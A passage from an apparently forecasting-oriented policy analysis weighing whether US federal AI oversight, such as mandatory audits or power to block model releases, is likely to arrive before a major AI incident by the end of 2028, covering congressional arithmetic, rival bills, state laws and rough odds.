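With *a* still at 0.2, raising *b* from 0.03 to 0.26 increases the chance that an incident comes first within three years from about 7 percent to 42 percent. The chance that oversight comes first falls by less, from 43 percent to 33 percent.

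### Congress after the midterms

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If they agree on a bill, they can pass it in the House without Republican votes. Ending debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate takes 60 votes, so with 56 seats they would need at least four Republicans. With those seats and every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Budget bills avoid the 60-vote rule, but the restrictions that kept a plan to abolish the audit board out of one in 2025 would probably keep AI audits out too.

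The Senate can reach 60 votes on a contested subject. According to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), a permitting bill of nearly 500 pages that changes several major environmental laws passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 in early December, with 46 House Democrats in favour. However, the majority party wanted that bill, and the president had said he would sign it.

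AI legislation lacks both advantages for now. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, as Crowell & Moring note, but Lori Trahan may lose the support of her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, over her rewrite. The rewrite would protect stronger state laws, widen incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, Lau and colleagues report. Trahan has released only a summary, so other members cannot yet commit to the text.

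Democrats are also divided. In June the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Some Democrats want much more than audits. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill against models that can improve themselves. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, has also won a House seat. He wants independently verified safety standards, and he has already seen legislators strip audits out of a bill.

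The rival bills would satisfy different definitions of oversight. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes, so its strongest power would begin only after the incident being forecast. The FRONTIER Act would satisfy the audit definition, and its emergency orders could arguably satisfy the blocking definition. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a right of access.

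Congress has not decided which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not stated a position on the committee question.

President Trump has accepted voluntary safety measures and used export controls, but his administration has fought binding rules even from his own party. In February the White House told Utah's Republican Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, the Republican who later objected to the three-year override of state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights, but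 no audits. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

The administration's main aim has been to displace state AI laws. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, the administration and House Republicans twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated bills, then turned to a package on children's online safety. In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. A bill that leaves stronger state laws in place would give him little of what he has asked for.

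### What the states may do

States can act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of government in six more states. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could matter for enforcement as much as for new laws.

California could move furthest if legislators adopt the independent testing and emergency shutdown powers that Newsom's experts recommended. Those measures would probably satisfy all three definitions for any developer that does business there. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the state Senate primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and could bring his bill back.

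Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for defying the White House. One primary is weak evidence, but Hendrix cites an early 2026 survey in which 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

A court could strike down any state law, or the federal government could override it. A forecaster should decide in advance whether a law that takes effect in 2027 but is no longer in force in 2028 counts as oversight.

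### The case for a federal law in 2027–28

From January, Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills get hearings and votes. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reported. The four Republican senators they need may be Hawley, who has his own bill, Chuck Grassley, who has sponsored whistleblower protection, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, who were discussing a safety bill in the autumn.

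The largest developers might also accept federal audits in exchange for a single set of rules, since they already face audits in Illinois. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published plans that include outside audits or testing. In September, Trump signed an accord under which six companies promised to use outside auditors, so he could present a law requiring audits as putting that accord into law. Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents seldom veto and which included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More incidents like those of 2026 would make passage more likely, and neither party will want to be seen doing nothing in a presidential election year.

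### The case against

Trump can refuse, and 11 Republican senators are unlikely to overrule a president of their own party on this. Republican leaders who might accept audits in exchange for an override of state laws have less reason to now that Trahan has removed most of the override. If she restores it, she may lose the state legislators and unions that opposed the June draft.

Some Democrats may also prefer to wait. Greg Casar urged his party not to settle for the permitting bill when Democrats were weeks away from controlling Congress, and he could similarly argue for rejecting a weak AI law and waiting until after the 2028 election. Congress may instead pass something else about AI and feel that it has acted. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill, but these limits would not let anyone inspect an American model.

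The companies' support is also shaky evidence that oversight will come before a major incident. Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). There has been agreement in Congress on the need for a law since at least the 2023 hearings, but Congress has not passed one.

### Rough odds to the end of 2028

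The case against seems stronger, mostly because of the veto. Congress has perhaps a one-in-five chance of requiring outside audits by the end of 2028, and a one-in-ten chance of giving a government body clear power to block a release. These are judgements, and others could reasonably halve or double them. Over two years, the two chances correspond to yearly rates of about 0.11 and 0.05. For a major AI incident, a yearly rate of 0.08 lies between the rates implied by the two expert sources.

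| Federal oversight means | Oversight first | Incident first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required audits | 18% | 13% | 68% |
| Power to block release | 9% | 14% | 77% |

On these numbers, federal audits are a little more likely than a catastrophe to come first, and a federal power to block releases is a little less likely. Either order could reverse within the range of forecasts for *b*. "Neither" is still the most likely result in both comparisons.

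### What should change the estimate

A sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often when a law is coming than when one is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a law requiring audits a 20 percent chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 4. Seeing a sign that is three times as likely if the law is going to pass as if it is not raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

These would be strong signs of a federal law:

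- Obernolte, or another Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, puts his name to Trahan's new text.
- A Senate version appears with four or more Republican sponsors.
- The White House names changes that would make a bill acceptable, instead of opposing it outright.
- Either chamber's defence bill in 2027 includes audits of frontier developers.

New bills, hearings and speeches deserve much less weight, because Congress produces them almost every year, even when it passes nothing. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. A public promise to veto the FRONTIER Act, or a Justice Department lawsuit against the Illinois audits, should lower the estimate.

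The most informative events for estimating the incident rate would be harms close to the threshold, such as an AI-run attack that causes several hundred million dollars in verified damage or kills a few people. Break-ins that cause little damage are weaker evidence, because developers may just have become better at finding and disclosing them. A year without an incident is also weak evidence that the rate is low, since even at Metaculus's high rate of 0.26 a year, there is a 77 percent chance that none occurs in a given year.
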